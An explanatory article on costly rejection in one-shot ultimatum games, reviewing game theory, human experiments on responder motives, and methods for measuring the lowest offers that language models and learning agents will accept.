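# Costly rejection by AI responders in one-shot ultimatum games

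## The ultimatum game and the responder's choice

The ultimatum game is a two-player bargaining game that economists use to study how people divide money. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a fixed sum, called the pie. The other player, the responder, accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder accepts, both receive the proposed amounts. If the responder rejects, both receive nothing. The players do not negotiate, and in the one-shot version they never meet again. Economists and psychologists have run thousands of experiments with the game since 1982, largely because human responders often turn down money. Researchers now put the same choice to AI systems.

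Suppose a proposer has $10 to split and offers the responder $3. If the responder accepts, it gets $3 and the proposer keeps $7. If it rejects the offer, both get nothing, so the rejection costs the responder $3 and the proposer $7. Had the offer been $1, a rejection would have cost the responder $1 and the proposer $9. The lower the offer, the less a rejection costs the responder and the more it costs the proposer. Rejecting any offer above zero is a costly rejection, since the responder gives up money it could have had.

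### Why theory predicts acceptance

*More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013), a survey of the field, defines the game formally. The proposer divides a pie *p* into a share *x* for itself and a share *y* for the responder, with *x* + *y* = *p*. The responder sees the division and chooses δ, which is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. The proposer then earns δ*x* and the responder earns δ*y*.

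Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, which means working out the last move first and then asking what an earlier player would do in anticipation of it. The last move here belongs to the responder. Suppose that the responder cares only about its own money and that an offer of *y* is on the table. Accepting yields *y* and rejecting yields 0, so the responder accepts whenever *y* is above zero. At exactly zero it is indifferent. Now step back to the proposer. A proposer who cares only about money, and who expects the responder to accept anything positive, has no reason to offer more than the smallest positive amount. If the players can split the $10 only in whole cents, the proposer offers one cent and keeps $9.99. (If the responder would also accept zero, the proposer keeps everything.)

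The game also has other Nash equilibria, in which neither player can gain by changing only its own plan. Suppose the responder plans to reject everything below $4 and the proposer offers $4. The proposer would lose by offering less, and the responder would gain nothing from a different plan because it already gets the $4. Any split can be an equilibrium of this kind. But if an offer of $3 came, carrying out the plan would mean giving up $3, and a responder who cares only about money would not do it. Subgame perfection, a stricter standard, requires each plan to be the best choice at every point in the game, including points that play never reaches. Only the equilibria with near-zero offers meet this standard.

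The prediction about the proposer requires a belief about another player, while the prediction about the responder requires only that the responder prefers more money to less and that the game is over. As Cooper and Kagel (2013) note in *Other-Regarding Preferences*, a handbook chapter on the experimental evidence, the responder has no backward induction to perform and no uncertainty about what the other player will do. This makes a responder's refusal easier to interpret than a proposer's generosity. A proposer who offers 40 per cent may care about fairness or may fear a refusal. Cooper and Kagel describe a comparison which suggests that fear explains much of the generosity. The most common offer was an equal split in the ultimatum game but zero in the dictator game, where the second player cannot refuse.

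A refusal is also harder to explain away than cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma or a public goods game, where a cooperating player gives up its own money but raises the total. Concern for the total could explain that choice. Güth and Kocher point out that rejection in the ultimatum game destroys the whole pie, so it goes against both self-interest and efficiency.

### What people do

The first experiment grew out of a 1977 workshop that offered game theorists and social psychologists money for experiments. Güth received 1,000 German marks and, with two students, ran the study reported in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982). The amounts to be divided ranged from 4 to 10 marks. According to the economist Armin Falk's lecture slides (*Experimental and behavioral economics*), 7 of the 21 proposers offered an equal split and the average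 offer was 37 per cent. One responder refused 1.20 marks out of 4, or 30 per cent. When experienced subjects played a week later, the average offer fell to 32 per cent, only two proposers offered half, and responders rejected 5 of the 21 offers.

Later experiments confirmed the pattern on a much larger scale, with average offers far above one cent in ten dollars. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers and 25 countries. The average offer was 40.4 per cent of the pie, and responders rejected 16.2 per cent of offers. Tisserand's *Ultimatum game*, a meta-analysis of 97 observations from 42 articles, reports a weighted average offer of 42.3 per cent.

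The 16 per cent rejection rate combines generous and low offers, and proposers make few low ones. In a pooled analysis of seven datasets, whose offer counts Cooper and Kagel reproduce, only about 4 per cent of some 3,900 offers fell below a fifth of the pie. The overall rate is therefore a poor guide to how responders treat low offers. Measuring that requires the acceptance function, the probability of accepting each possible offer. In Güth and Kocher's summary, human responders almost always accept offers of 40 to 50 per cent, and acceptance approaches zero quite quickly below 20 per cent. *Social preferences across different populations*, a meta-analysis comparing the ultimatum and dictator games, gives a slightly milder summary, in which most responders reject offers of 20 per cent or less.

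Results from individual laboratories vary considerably around these summaries. In a brain-imaging experiment, *Lower dorsal striatum activation in association with neuroticism*, responders faced splits of €10 and rejected the low offers at the rates below. The last column shows what a proposer would earn on average by making each offer repeatedly, calculated from those rates.

| Offer to responder | Rejected | Proposer's average earnings |
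|---|---|---|
| €1 of €10 | 88.1% | €1.07 |
| €2 of €10 | 75.8% | €1.94 |
| €3 of €10 | 56.7% | €3.03 |
| €5 of €10 | 5.1% | €4.75 |

Against responders like these, even a proposer who doesn't care about fairness should offer half. But in another laboratory study, *The impact of unfairness experience on cooperative behavior*, responders rejected only 42 per cent of the most unfair offers and 13 per cent of the moderately unfair ones. Oosterbeek and colleagues found average rejection rates from 0 to 40 per cent across their studies. There is no single human rejection rate to compare an AI responder with, although people nearly everywhere reject smaller shares more often.

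Larger sums make people reject offers less often. Cooper and Kagel report an experiment by Robert Slonim and Alvin Roth in the Slovak Republic, where the largest pie was worth three months' average wages. When offered 40 per cent of the pie or less, responders refused 40 per cent of the time at the lowest stakes and 17 per cent at the highest. In a more extreme experiment, whose instructions encouraged proposers to offer little, responders at the highest stakes rejected 1 offer in 24. The share offered also matters. In regressions by Oosterbeek and colleagues, enlarging the average pie by 48 per cent lowered the rejection rate only as much as raising the offered share by one percentage point. They excluded experiments with hypothetical money, so their averages cover only people who played for real money.

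### Two kinds of AI responder

The AI systems that researchers have put in the responder's seat are of two kinds, and they come to their choices in different ways.

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It produces an answer by predicting one token, adding it to the text and predicting again. The text it starts from is the prompt. A responder's prompt contains the rules, the offer and a request for a decision. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, tested six models as both proposer and responder and kept the prompts plain to avoid suggesting an answer. Their proposer prompts are a few sentences long, with a separate instruction that sets the format of the reply. They cleared the model's context before each repetition so that earlier games could not influence later ones.

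Repetition is necessary because the same prompt need not produce the same answer. The model assigns each candidate token a score and turns the scores into probabilities, and a setting called the sampling temperature controls how sharply those probabilities favour the leading candidate. If only "accept" and "reject" are possible, with scores *a* and *r*, the probability of acceptance at temperature *T* is

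P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *r*) / *T*)).

Suppose a model's score for "accept" is one point higher than its score for "reject". The model accepts 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88 per cent at 0.5, and its acceptance rate approaches 100 per cent as the temperature approaches zero. Lowering the temperature therefore moves the rejection rate from 27 per cent towards zero without changing the scores. Güth and Kocher argue that mistakes and confusion cannot explain why people reject substantial offers so often. With a language model, the experimenter sets part of the noise by choosing the temperature, so a rejection rate is hard to interpret unless the temperature is also reported.

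Two further stages of training affect how a model responds to such a prompt. A model trained only to predict text may continue a question in any plausible way, including with more questions. Instruction tuning trains it on examples of requests and suitable replies, so that it answers. Developers commonly add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and training then makes the kind they prefer more likely. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that this step made some models too generous as proposers, since a few of them gave away well over half the pie. They did not compare the same model before and after the step, so this remains a conjecture.

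Reasoning training rewards a model for solving problems, typically ones with checkable answers, and the model learns to write out long working before it replies. Araujo and Uhlig allowed 2,000 tokens per answer for a version of DeepSeek-R1, whose working tends to be long, and 200 for the other models. Such a model can work through the backward induction above before it answers, which may push it towards acceptance.

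A reinforcement-learning agent need not use language. It observes a situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. For a responder the situation is the offer, so the policy is an acceptance function. If the reward is the money earned, the agent receives 2 when it accepts an offer of $2 and 0 when it rejects it. A simple learner keeps an estimate of each action's value and, after taking an action, moves that action's estimate a fraction of the way, say a tenth, towards the reward it received. Its estimate for accepting $2 then climbs from 0 to 0.2, to 0.38, and on towards 2, while its estimate for rejecting stays at 0, so with enough practice it accepts.

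Such an agent may still reject low offers if its reward includes something besides the money from the present game, such as a penalty for unequal shares or the proceeds of later rounds. It may also reject them because it has not finished learning. Roth and Ido Erev, and separately John Gale, Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson, proposed incomplete learning in 1995 as an account of human play, and Cooper and Kagel explain the mechanism. Refusing a low offer costs a responder little, so responders learn slowly to accept. A refusal costs the proposer a lot, so proposers quickly learn to stop making low offers, and responders then get hardly any practice at accepting them. Two purely selfish learners can therefore settle on fair offers, with the responder still ready to refuse low ones, even though neither has any preference for refusal.

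Evidence from human responders is hard to reconcile with this theory. Cooper and Dutcher (2011), in *The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games*, pooled the seven datasets mentioned above and found that responders became more likely to reject low offers as they gained experience, whereas a learner who responds only to monetary payoffs should become less likely to. Unfinished learning could still explain rejections by an artificial agent, whose reward is known and which learns only from that reward.

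### The question

Do AI responders reject positive offers in one-shot ultimatum games, where rejecting means giving up the offered share and can't influence later rounds? If so, why? People who reject such offers may dislike unequal shares as such (inequity aversion) or want to punish the proposer. An AI system might reject for similar reasons, because its training text contains many examples of people rejecting offers, because of randomness in sampling, or because its policy is only partly trained. The response is "reject" in every case, so it can't be used on its own to tell these causes apart.

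The answer affects how far one can rely on an agent's fairness once its incentives change. If an agent refuses bad deals only to win better ones later, it has learned a bargaining tactic, and there is little reason to expect it to keep refusing in a last round or against an anonymous counterpart. Refusing even when nothing can follow shows a disposition that does not depend on future gain, though this isn't necessarily good for the person the agent acts for, who loses the $3. Araujo and Uhlig urge careful testing before anyone deploys such agents in economic settings, and the one-shot game is one of the few tests in which fairness and payoff favor different choices.

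## What a one-shot rejection can and cannot show

A rejection in a one-shot game is good evidence against strategic explanations, in which a responder gives up money now to gain more later. It is much weaker evidence for any particular motive, because a concern for fairness, spite, pride and error can all produce the same refusal.

### Why refusals are better evidence than offers

A proposer may make a fair offer out of generosity or only to avoid rejection. *Social versus Moral preferences in the Ultimatum Game* (Capraro, 2018) reviews attempts to find out how much of human generosity is strategic in this way. When Roth and colleagues ran the game in four countries in 1991, the most common offer was the one that earned proposers the most, given how often responders refused. But a 2002 study by Lin and Sunder found that 60 per cent of proposers offered more than the money-maximising amount,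 and in most of the 15 small-scale societies that Joseph Henrich and colleagues studied, the most common offer was also well above it. People's offers seem to combine calculation with some other motive, and we cannot tell from an offer alone how much each contributed.

Language models' offers are no easier to interpret. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) compared ten models' offers in the ultimatum game with their offers in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse. Only five offered more in the ultimatum game. A model that offers the same in both may have a fixed view of what is fair, or it may not have considered the possibility of refusal. Araujo and Uhlig found that even the very large shares some models gave away reflected the risk of refusal.

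The responder moves last, so it doesn't have to consider how another player will react. It knows exactly what it will earn if it accepts or rejects, so its attitude to risk can't matter, and rejecting the offer won't lead later proposers to treat it better. If it has understood the rules and still rejects the offer on purpose, it must care about something besides its own earnings.

With human responders, it is harder than it looks to establish that nothing can follow from a rejection, because an experimenter is usually watching. *Do humans really punish altruistically* cites evidence that people who observe unfair treatment punish significantly less when they are sure no one will see their decision. It also warns that asking people to respond to a series of increasingly unfair splits can suggest that they ought to vary their answers. Both points come from research on third-party punishment,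 in which a bystander pays to penalise an unfair player, but responders in ultimatum experiments have much the same audience.

### Inequity aversion and the threshold it implies

The best-known account of what a refusing responder cares about comes from Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999). In their model a player *i*, facing another player *j*, values its own money but loses utility when the two payoffs differ:

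U*ᵢ* = *xᵢ* − α · max(*xⱼ* − *xᵢ*, 0) − β · max(*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*, 0)

Here *xᵢ* and *xⱼ* are the two players' payoffs. The weight α applies when player *i* is behind, and β applies when it is ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β lies between 0 and 1 and is no larger than α, so being behind hurts a player at least as much as being ahead by the same amount.

To find the lowest share that such a responder accepts, set the pie to 1 and let the offer be a share *s* below one half. Accepting gives the responder *s* and the proposer 1 − *s*, which puts the responder behind by 1 − 2*s*. Its utility is then *s* − α(1 − 2*s*). Rejecting leaves both players with nothing, so there is no gap and the utility is 0. The responder accepts when

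*s* − α(1 − 2*s*) ≥ 0, that is, when *s*(1 + 2α) ≥ α.

The threshold share is therefore

*s*\* = α / (1 + 2α).

The table applies the formula to the four values of α that Fehr and Schmidt used to describe a mixed population.

| α | Threshold share | Lowest acceptable offer from $10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | any positive amount |
| 0.5 | 25% | $2.50 |
| 1 | 33.3% | $3.34 |
| 4 | 44.4% | $4.45 |

An offer of $3 out of $10 puts the responder $4 behind. With α at 0.5, accepting is worth 3 − 2 = 1, so the responder accepts. With α at 1, accepting is worth 3 − 4 = −1, so the responder rejects. Raising α from 0 to 0.5 raises the smallest share the responder will accept by 25 percentage points, while raising α from 1 to 4 raises it by only 11. That share stays below one half for every value of α, so the model cannot account for a responder who rejects an equal split.

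The function also ignores the size of the pie, because its threshold is a share, yet Slonim and Roth's Slovak responders refused less often when the stakes were high. People also occasionally refuse more than half the pie. Capraro thinks aversion to being ahead easily explains such refusals, but in this function they require β to exceed 1. A player with such a β would throw away a dollar just to reduce its lead by a dollar, and Fehr and Schmidt rule that out by assumption.

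### Other reasons to refuse

A responder can also reject a low offer without minding inequality as such. It may want to answer an unkind act with another, which economists call negative reciprocity. It may be spiteful, wanting to end up better off than the proposer even at a cost to itself. Capraro points out that spite and inequity aversion lead a responder to the same choice when the offer is low. A responder may also reject the offer because it doesn't want to see itself as someone who puts up with such treatment.

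Regret is a less likely motive here than in most decisions. People usually regret a choice when they learn that the alternative would have turned out better, but a responder is given both payoffs, including the zero for rejecting, before it chooses and learns nothing afterward. It might still reject to avoid feeling bad about having taken a poor deal, but that motive is hard to distinguish from self-image.

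A rejection may also be an error. A responder may misread the rules, confuse the two roles or press the wrong key, and a language model may sample the less likely word. Researchers can check for error by looking at equal splits, because hardly any of the other motives gives a reason to refuse one. If a responder rejects 10 per cent of equal splits, error is enough to explain a similar rejection rate for low offers.

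A responder might also refuse because it believes refusing is right. Capraro asked 176 people what minimum offer it is morally right to accept, and 72 per cent said half. To test whether such beliefs drive behaviour, he had people play the ultimatum game and also choose between two ways of paying three people, either 13 cents each or 15, 23 and 13 cents. He described the equal payment as the "nice" choice to some participants and the payment with the larger total as the "nice" choice to others. Someone who generally wants to do the right thing should choose whichever payment is described as "nice". Capraro found that moral preferences of this kind had no causal effect on behaviour in the ultimatum game, and that inequity aversion best explained high minimum demands.

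Other evidence suggests that morality plays a larger role. Capraro himself cites a 2017 experiment by Kimmo Eriksson and colleagues in which people rejected offers less often, and judged rejection more wrong, when the instructions called it "payoff reduction". The wording could also matter in tests of language models, because the name of the option is part of the prompt.

Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025) make a bold claim about spite as a motive in *Social preferences or moral concerns*. They add a term to Fehr and Schmidt's function. A player gives weight κ, between 0 and 1, to the payoff it would receive if the other player followed the same strategy, and correspondingly less weight to the payoff it actually expects. The term formalizes the question "what if everyone did this?" When κ is zero, the function is the same as Fehr and Schmidt's. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe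 then set β to zero and work out the best strategy for someone who does not yet know which role they will play.

They prove that, for any κ below 1, such a person refuses some positive offers if and only if α is above zero. Moral concern alone makes the person offer more as a proposer but never makes them refuse, though it amplifies an existing dislike of being behind. If the person values money linearly and would offer at least as much as they demand, the threshold is α / (1 − κ + 2α). With α at 0.5, it rises from 25 per cent when κ is zero to about 31 per cent when κ is 0.4.

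Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe describe this as proof that spite is necessary and sufficient for rejecting positive offers. However, they use "spite" for any α above zero and acknowledge that, in their setting, it is equivalent to an aversion to disadvantageous inequality. Their theorem therefore supports dislike of being behind, rather than moral universalising, as the source of refusals, but it does not distinguish a responder who wants equal shares from one who can't bear to see the other player ahead. Their function also omits reciprocity, so spite is "necessary" only among the motives they included.

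### Changing what a refusal does

Experimenters try to separate these motives by changing one feature of the game at a time. They can let the proposer keep their share even if the responder rejects the offer, set the offer at random, or remove the proposer's fairer options. The table shows how a responder with each motive should respond to a low offer under each change.

| Motive | Refusal leaves the proposer's share intact | Chance picks the split, a person keeps the rest | Proposer had no fairer option |
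|---|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Spite | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Reciprocity | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Self-image | Reject | Mostly accept | Mostly accept |
| Error | No change | No change | No change |

In the impunity game, the proposer keeps its share whatever the responder does, so an inequity-averse responder should accept every offer. Rejecting leaves the responder with nothing and the proposer with 1 − *s*, for a utility of −α(1 − *s*). Accepting gives a utility of *s* − α(1 − 2*s*), which is higher by *s*(1 + α), a positive amount for any α. Rejecting costs the responder money, punishes nobody and widens the gap between the two payoffs, so a responder who rejects must be expressing anger, protecting its self-image or making a mistake.

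Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023), in *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, compared the ultimatum and impunity games in ten laboratory sessions. Each participant played 48 games with anonymous, randomly changing partners, switching between the two sets of rules every twelve games. Proposers could offer only an equal split or 20 per cent, and they did not know which rules applied, so low offers were equally common under both. Proposers learned nothing about refusals until the end, when they saw only their total points. Responders therefore could not use a refusal to change a proposer's later offers or to build a reputation.

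Responders refused 33.3 per cent of the unfair offers in the ultimatum game and 6.5 per cent in the impunity game, where refusing does not reduce the proposer's payoff. Most refusals in the ultimatum game, then, depended on being able to reduce that payoff. The 6.5 per cent is also a rough upper limit on refusals made by mistake, because a careless refusal costs the responder the same in both games and should be about equally common in each. Participants reported more anger over unfair offers in the impunity game, even though they usually accepted them there. Frowning, measured with electrodes on the face, did not predict refusal.

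Earlier impunity experiments gave conflicting results. Buskens and colleagues contrast work by Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick, whose responders hardly ever refused, with experiments by Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues, who found refusal rates comparable to those in the ultimatum game. Yamagishi's group attributed the difference to wording, since Bolton and Zwick had not used the terms "accept" and "reject". Buskens and colleagues used those terms and still saw few refusals, which counts against that explanation. They suspect that the preset offers in Yamagishi's experiments made participants doubt that a real proposer's money was at stake. The dispute is unresolved, and *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions*, which also used modified anonymous games, favors the emotional explanation.

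### Changing where the offer comes from

The mini-ultimatum game keeps the consequences of refusal and varies the proposer's alternatives. Armin Falk, Fehr and Urs Fischbacher used it in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (2003). Their proposers chose between just two splits of ten points. One was always eight for the proposer and two for the responder, while the alternative changed from game to game. Responders refused the 8–2 split at these rates:

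| Proposer's alternative (proposer–responder) | Responders who refused 8–2 |
|---|---|
| 5–5 | 44% |
| 2–8 | 27% |
| 8–2 (no real choice) | 18% |
| 10–0 | 9% |

Under Fehr and Schmidt's function, all four rejection rates should be equal, since the offer's payoffs are the same in every case. But responders refused far more often when the proposer had passed up an equal split, so intentions clearly matter. Even when the proposer had no other option, 18 per cent still refused, which is explained by inequity aversion or spite rather than reciprocity.

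Another way to remove intentions is to let chance or a machine make the offer. In *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair* (1995), Sally Blount asked people for the lowest amount out of $10 that they would accept. They demanded about $2.90 on average when another participant chose the split and kept the rest, and about $1.20 when a random draw determined the split but another participant still received the rest. Since the payoffs were the same, the $1.70 difference reflects how people responded to another person's choice. The remaining $1.20 fits a dislike of unequal outcomes.

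Alan Sanfey and colleagues, in *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game* (2003), had 19 people respond to offers from human partners and from a computer while in a brain scanner. The participants refused offers of $1 and $2 out of $10 significantly more often when a person made them. This comparison isolates the effect of intention less well than Blount's, because a computer has no unkind intention but also has no use for the money. Either difference could explain why people accepted its low offers more often.

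### Refusing offers from machines in 2026

These older results suggest that people are more lenient with machines, but a large set of newer experiments challenges that. *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm* (Eng and Yam, 2026) describes a pilot study, four main studies and a supplemental one on how people punish machines that do wrong. *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm* (Dolan, 2026) reports that more than 6,000 people took part, and that they gave up their own money to retaliate against unfair machines as often as against unfair humans. Eng and Yam's abstract is less specific, stating that people see machines as capable of wrongdoing and "punish them accordingly".

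They were mainly interested in what people get out of punishing. In the first study, participants felt that punishing a machine achieved less justice than punishing a person, though later studies replicated only some of the findings. Dolan adds that people felt a stronger sense of justice when the machine responded by sounding hurt or promising fairer offers. If people retaliate against machines as often as against other people but get satisfaction from it less reliably, then they are not refusing offers simply to get that satisfaction.

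Another experiment, closer to the standard one-shot game, did find a difference. In *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026), 626 online participants each received a single offer of 10 cents out of a dollar, with real money at stake. The researchers told some that the proposer was another participant and others that it was a recently developed AI. Acceptance was 37.5 per cent when the offer appeared to come from a person and 49.2 per cent when it appeared to come from an AI. Participants thought the AI relied more on reason than on feeling, and the researchers argue that this belief made participants more calculating in their own responses. But participants reported the belief only after deciding, so they may have adjusted it to fit their decision.

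The two results conflict over whether people treat machines and humans equally, but both show people giving up money to reject a machine's offer. Even in the experiment that found more leniency toward the AI, about half the participants rejected its offer. Part of the conflict may come from what participants believed would happen to the machine's share. *Social preferences toward humans and machines* reviews more than 160 studies of people cooperating with machines and reports drastic differences in how experimenters set the machine's payoffs and what they told participants about them. An inequity-averse responder can make the usual comparison of payoffs if the machine's share goes to a person, but has nobody to compare with if the money disappears.

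*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) reports an experiment in which people bargained with another person or with a GPT-based agent. In one condition, the agent's earnings could affect another participant. But the game had three stages of alternating offers, so refusing an early offer did not end the bargaining.

### Are people who refuse also prosocial?

None of these controls separates inequity aversion from spite, which have identical rows in the table of motives. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to look at how the same person behaves in other settings. The dictator game is the obvious choice, because an inequity-averse person should share (if β is high enough) and a spiteful one should keep everything.

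This comparison is at the centre of a long dispute about strong reciprocity, the idea that people tend to reward kindness and punish unkindness at their own expense, even with no prospect of gain. Its supporters cite ultimatum refusals as important evidence. In *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game* (2012), Yamagishi and colleagues objected that if a single preference for fairness led people both to punish and to reward, those who refuse unfair offers should also cooperate more in other games. They found no correlation between the two. Pablo Brañas-Garza and colleagues (2014), whose work Capraro reviews, identified people who refuse low offers in the ultimatum game and give nothing in the dictator game.

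Evidence from outside the laboratory supports this. In *Is costly punishment altruistic?*, Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues (2016) found that adults with a record of extraordinary real-life altruism punished unfair offers no more often than a control group did. The researchers suggest calling such punishment "costly" rather than "altruistic".

Defenders of the fairness reading can reply that refusers are a mixed group. Brañas-Garza and colleagues also found refusers who give generously as dictators. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe estimated their model on data from an earlier experiment and sorted people into three types. The model predicts that two of these types will refuse positive offers, one that gives nothing as a dictator and one that gives a substantial share. Buskens and colleagues found that a brain response associated with violated expectations predicted refusals among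 prosocial responders. Some refusals do seem to come from a concern for fairness, but we can't identify them from the refusals alone.

The objection also leaves the basic inference intact, since a spiteful responder gives up money with no later return just as a fair-minded one does. But it does mean that we cannot conclude an agent is fair because it refuses unfair offers. For an AI system, the obvious remedy is to have the same system divide money as a dictator too. Even that is not conclusive, because, as Capraro warns, giving in the dictator game partly reflects a general wish to do the right thing.

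### Could refusal be a habit from repeated dealings?

Outside the laboratory, people mostly bargain with others they may meet again, or whose friends they may meet, so being known to refuse bad deals gets them better ones. Participants may bring the habit of refusing bad deals to an anonymous one-shot game. On this view, their refusals are strategic but misapplied, because an anonymous refusal can't build a reputation.

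Evolutionary models give the argument some support. Martin Nowak, Karen Page and Karl Sigmund showed in 2000 that fairness evolves when proposers can find out what a responder has refused in the past. Other models, including one by Gale, Binmore and Samuelson and a 2013 model by David Rand and colleagues, produce refusals without reputation. But Akdeniz and van Veelen, in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, conclude that biased mutation is the main source of the results in these two. If new strategies arise with demands spread over the whole range, most demand well above zero, and a steady supply of them can keep the average demand up even while selection favours accepting low offers. The two models are therefore weak evidence that selection alone would favour refusing low offers in one-shot games.

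The usual reply separates the origin of a disposition from what it does now. A person who understands that nothing can follow and refuses anyway is not calculating a later gain, whatever the history of the impulse. This is a fair answer to the charge that the refusal is strategic, but on this account the refusal may still be less stable than a considered preference. Capraro cites two experiments on timing that give this some support. In one, an imposed delay made people refuse low offers less often, and in the other, time pressure made them refuse more often.

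Other results don't fit the idea that refusal is a simple reflex. In the study by Buskens and colleagues, responders saw the same low offers under both sets of rules but mostly refused only where refusing hurt the proposer. A habit triggered by low offers would have shown up in both games. If the habit were merely misapplied, practice with anonymous strangers should weaken it, but Cooper and Dutcher found that people refused low offers more often as they gained experience. An artificial agent trained over many rounds can also carry a habit into a single game, but the experimenter can alter its training and see whether the refusals disappear.

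## Eliciting the lowest offer a model will accept

A researcher can look for the lowest offer a model will accept by asking it for a number, or by making offers and recording its answers. The stated number is the model's minimum acceptable offer. The recorded answers give an acceptance function, and the rejection threshold is the offer at which that function passes one half. A responder with a fixed preference would give the same figure both ways. People don't always, and there is little reason to assume a language model will.

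### Asking for a number

In most studies, researchers ask the model to state its lowest acceptable offer, because one short conversation yields an answer in dollars. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, told the model that it was a helpful assistant, invited it to play a game and then explained the rules for dividing $100. They added an example in which the proposer keeps $60 and offers $40, and the responder accepts. Finally, they asked for the smallest amount the model would accept as responder, written as a single figure in double square brackets so that a program could find it.

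Researchers asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, for the lowest offer they would accept, and collected 100 valid answers from each. GPT-4o answered $1 all 100 times, as backward induction implies it should. Llama and Qwen also set significantly lower minimums than human players did, but DeepSeek did not.

The $40 example could have anchored these answers, since it shows a responder accepting that offer. GPT-4o's answer stayed below $40, but the example may have moved the other three. Wang and colleagues removed the example only in a separate set of budgeting tasks, where the effect varied by model and task, so its influence on responders is unknown. A researcher could measure it by varying the example, say with one that has an $80/$20 split and one that ends in a rejection.

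Wang and colleagues also tested a version in which the model had to pick its minimum from 21 options, running from $0 to $100 in steps of $5. Across four models and five decisions (the responder's and four from other roles and games), switching to a list significantly shifted the answers in 11 of 20 cases. For GPT-4o as responder, some shift was unavoidable because $1, which it had given as an open-ended answer, was not on the list. They recommend open-ended answers wherever possible, partly because a list of options may prompt a model to recall similar material from its training text or to guess the purpose of the experiment.

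Asking for a minimum also has a weakness with any answer format, which is that the model describes a policy but never has to carry it out. Wang and colleagues do not tell the model that its figure will decide anything. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) asks the responder for a whole number of dollars out of $100 and explains that if the other player offers less, the responder rejects and both get nothing. This ties the number to its consequence, but the model still never faces a particular offer. A single number also cannot show whether the model would refuse a slightly lower offer every time or only half the time.

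Benchmarks from 2026 still use the direct question. In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) put it to 20 models in almost the same words, without the $60/$40 example. They scored each model by how many dollars, on average, its answers would have to move to match the distribution of human players' answers. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all scored exactly 32.4, as they would if all three gave the same number every time. The score does not show what the models answered, or even whether their answers were too low or too high.

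Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026) used the same wording in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* and collected ten valid answers per prompt from GPT-4.1. Without a persona, the model's choices in most of their games fell on one or two points. Their human data, like those of the other two teams, come from the classroom platform MobLab, and they note that many of its players had no money at stake. The gap between a model's stated minimum and the MobLab figures therefore does not show how far the model differs from people who gave up real money.

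### Making the offers

With an offer schedule, the model makes a series of decisions instead of stating its policy. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) describes a typical version. Each prompt gives an offer, the size of the pot, and a warning that rejecting leaves both players with $0, and the model must answer with one word, ACCEPT or REJECT. The experiment covers a range of unfair splits and pot sizes, and it rotates several equivalent wordings so that a result doesn't depend on one phrasing.

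Data of this kind can show where acceptance starts to rise, how steeply it rises and whether it ever falls as offers improve. Much of this information is lost if the researcher reports only an average. The main measure in *Sparks of Rationality* is the rejection rate across all the offers in the set, so it depends on which offers are included. A model that rejects everything below 25 per cent and accepts the rest would have a rejection rate of 50 per cent on offers of 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent, and 67 per cent if the 40 per cent offer were left out.

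The schedule can also go into a single prompt, as it does in a survey of people. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset for building digital copies of survey respondents, lists all six whole-dollar splits of a $5 pie, with an accept and a reject option for each. This is a different test for a language model, because the model can see every offer before it decides on any of them. Each answer it writes also becomes part of the text from which it produces the next, so six answers from one conversation are not independent observations.

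Wang and colleagues found that such bundling can make small models' choices much less consistent. In their budgeting tasks, they scored 25 decisions on a scale where 1 means perfectly consistent with maximising some stable preference. When they put all 25 decisions in one prompt instead of asking one at a time, Qwen's score on the risk task fell from 0.980 to 0.739 and Llama's from 0.953 to 0.841. GPT-4o and DeepSeek hardly changed. Even the one-at-a-time version kept the earlier exchanges in context, which only a new conversation for every offer prevents.

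In *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025) also recorded decisions on actual offers. They tested Gemma-7B, a small open model from Google, on pies of 2 to 10 units, allowing only whole-unit offers and repeating each configuration 100 times at a temperature of 1. They defined the threshold as the lowest offer that the model accepted more than half the time. The threshold was close to 1 unit, meaning the model accepted any positive offer.

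Their offers came from a proposer, not from a fixed list. In versions that gave the players male or female names, the average offer was between 46 and 48 per cent of the pie. If offers in the standard version were similar, low offers were rare and the threshold is based on few responses. A fixed list avoids this problem because it includes each offer equally often.

### Testing one offer

The simplest design makes the same offer to every responder. The online experiment did this by offering 626 people 10 cents out of a dollar, and a single trial from *Sparks of Rationality* would apply the same design to a model. The prompt states, for instance, that the proposer offers $20 of $100 and asks the model to accept or reject.

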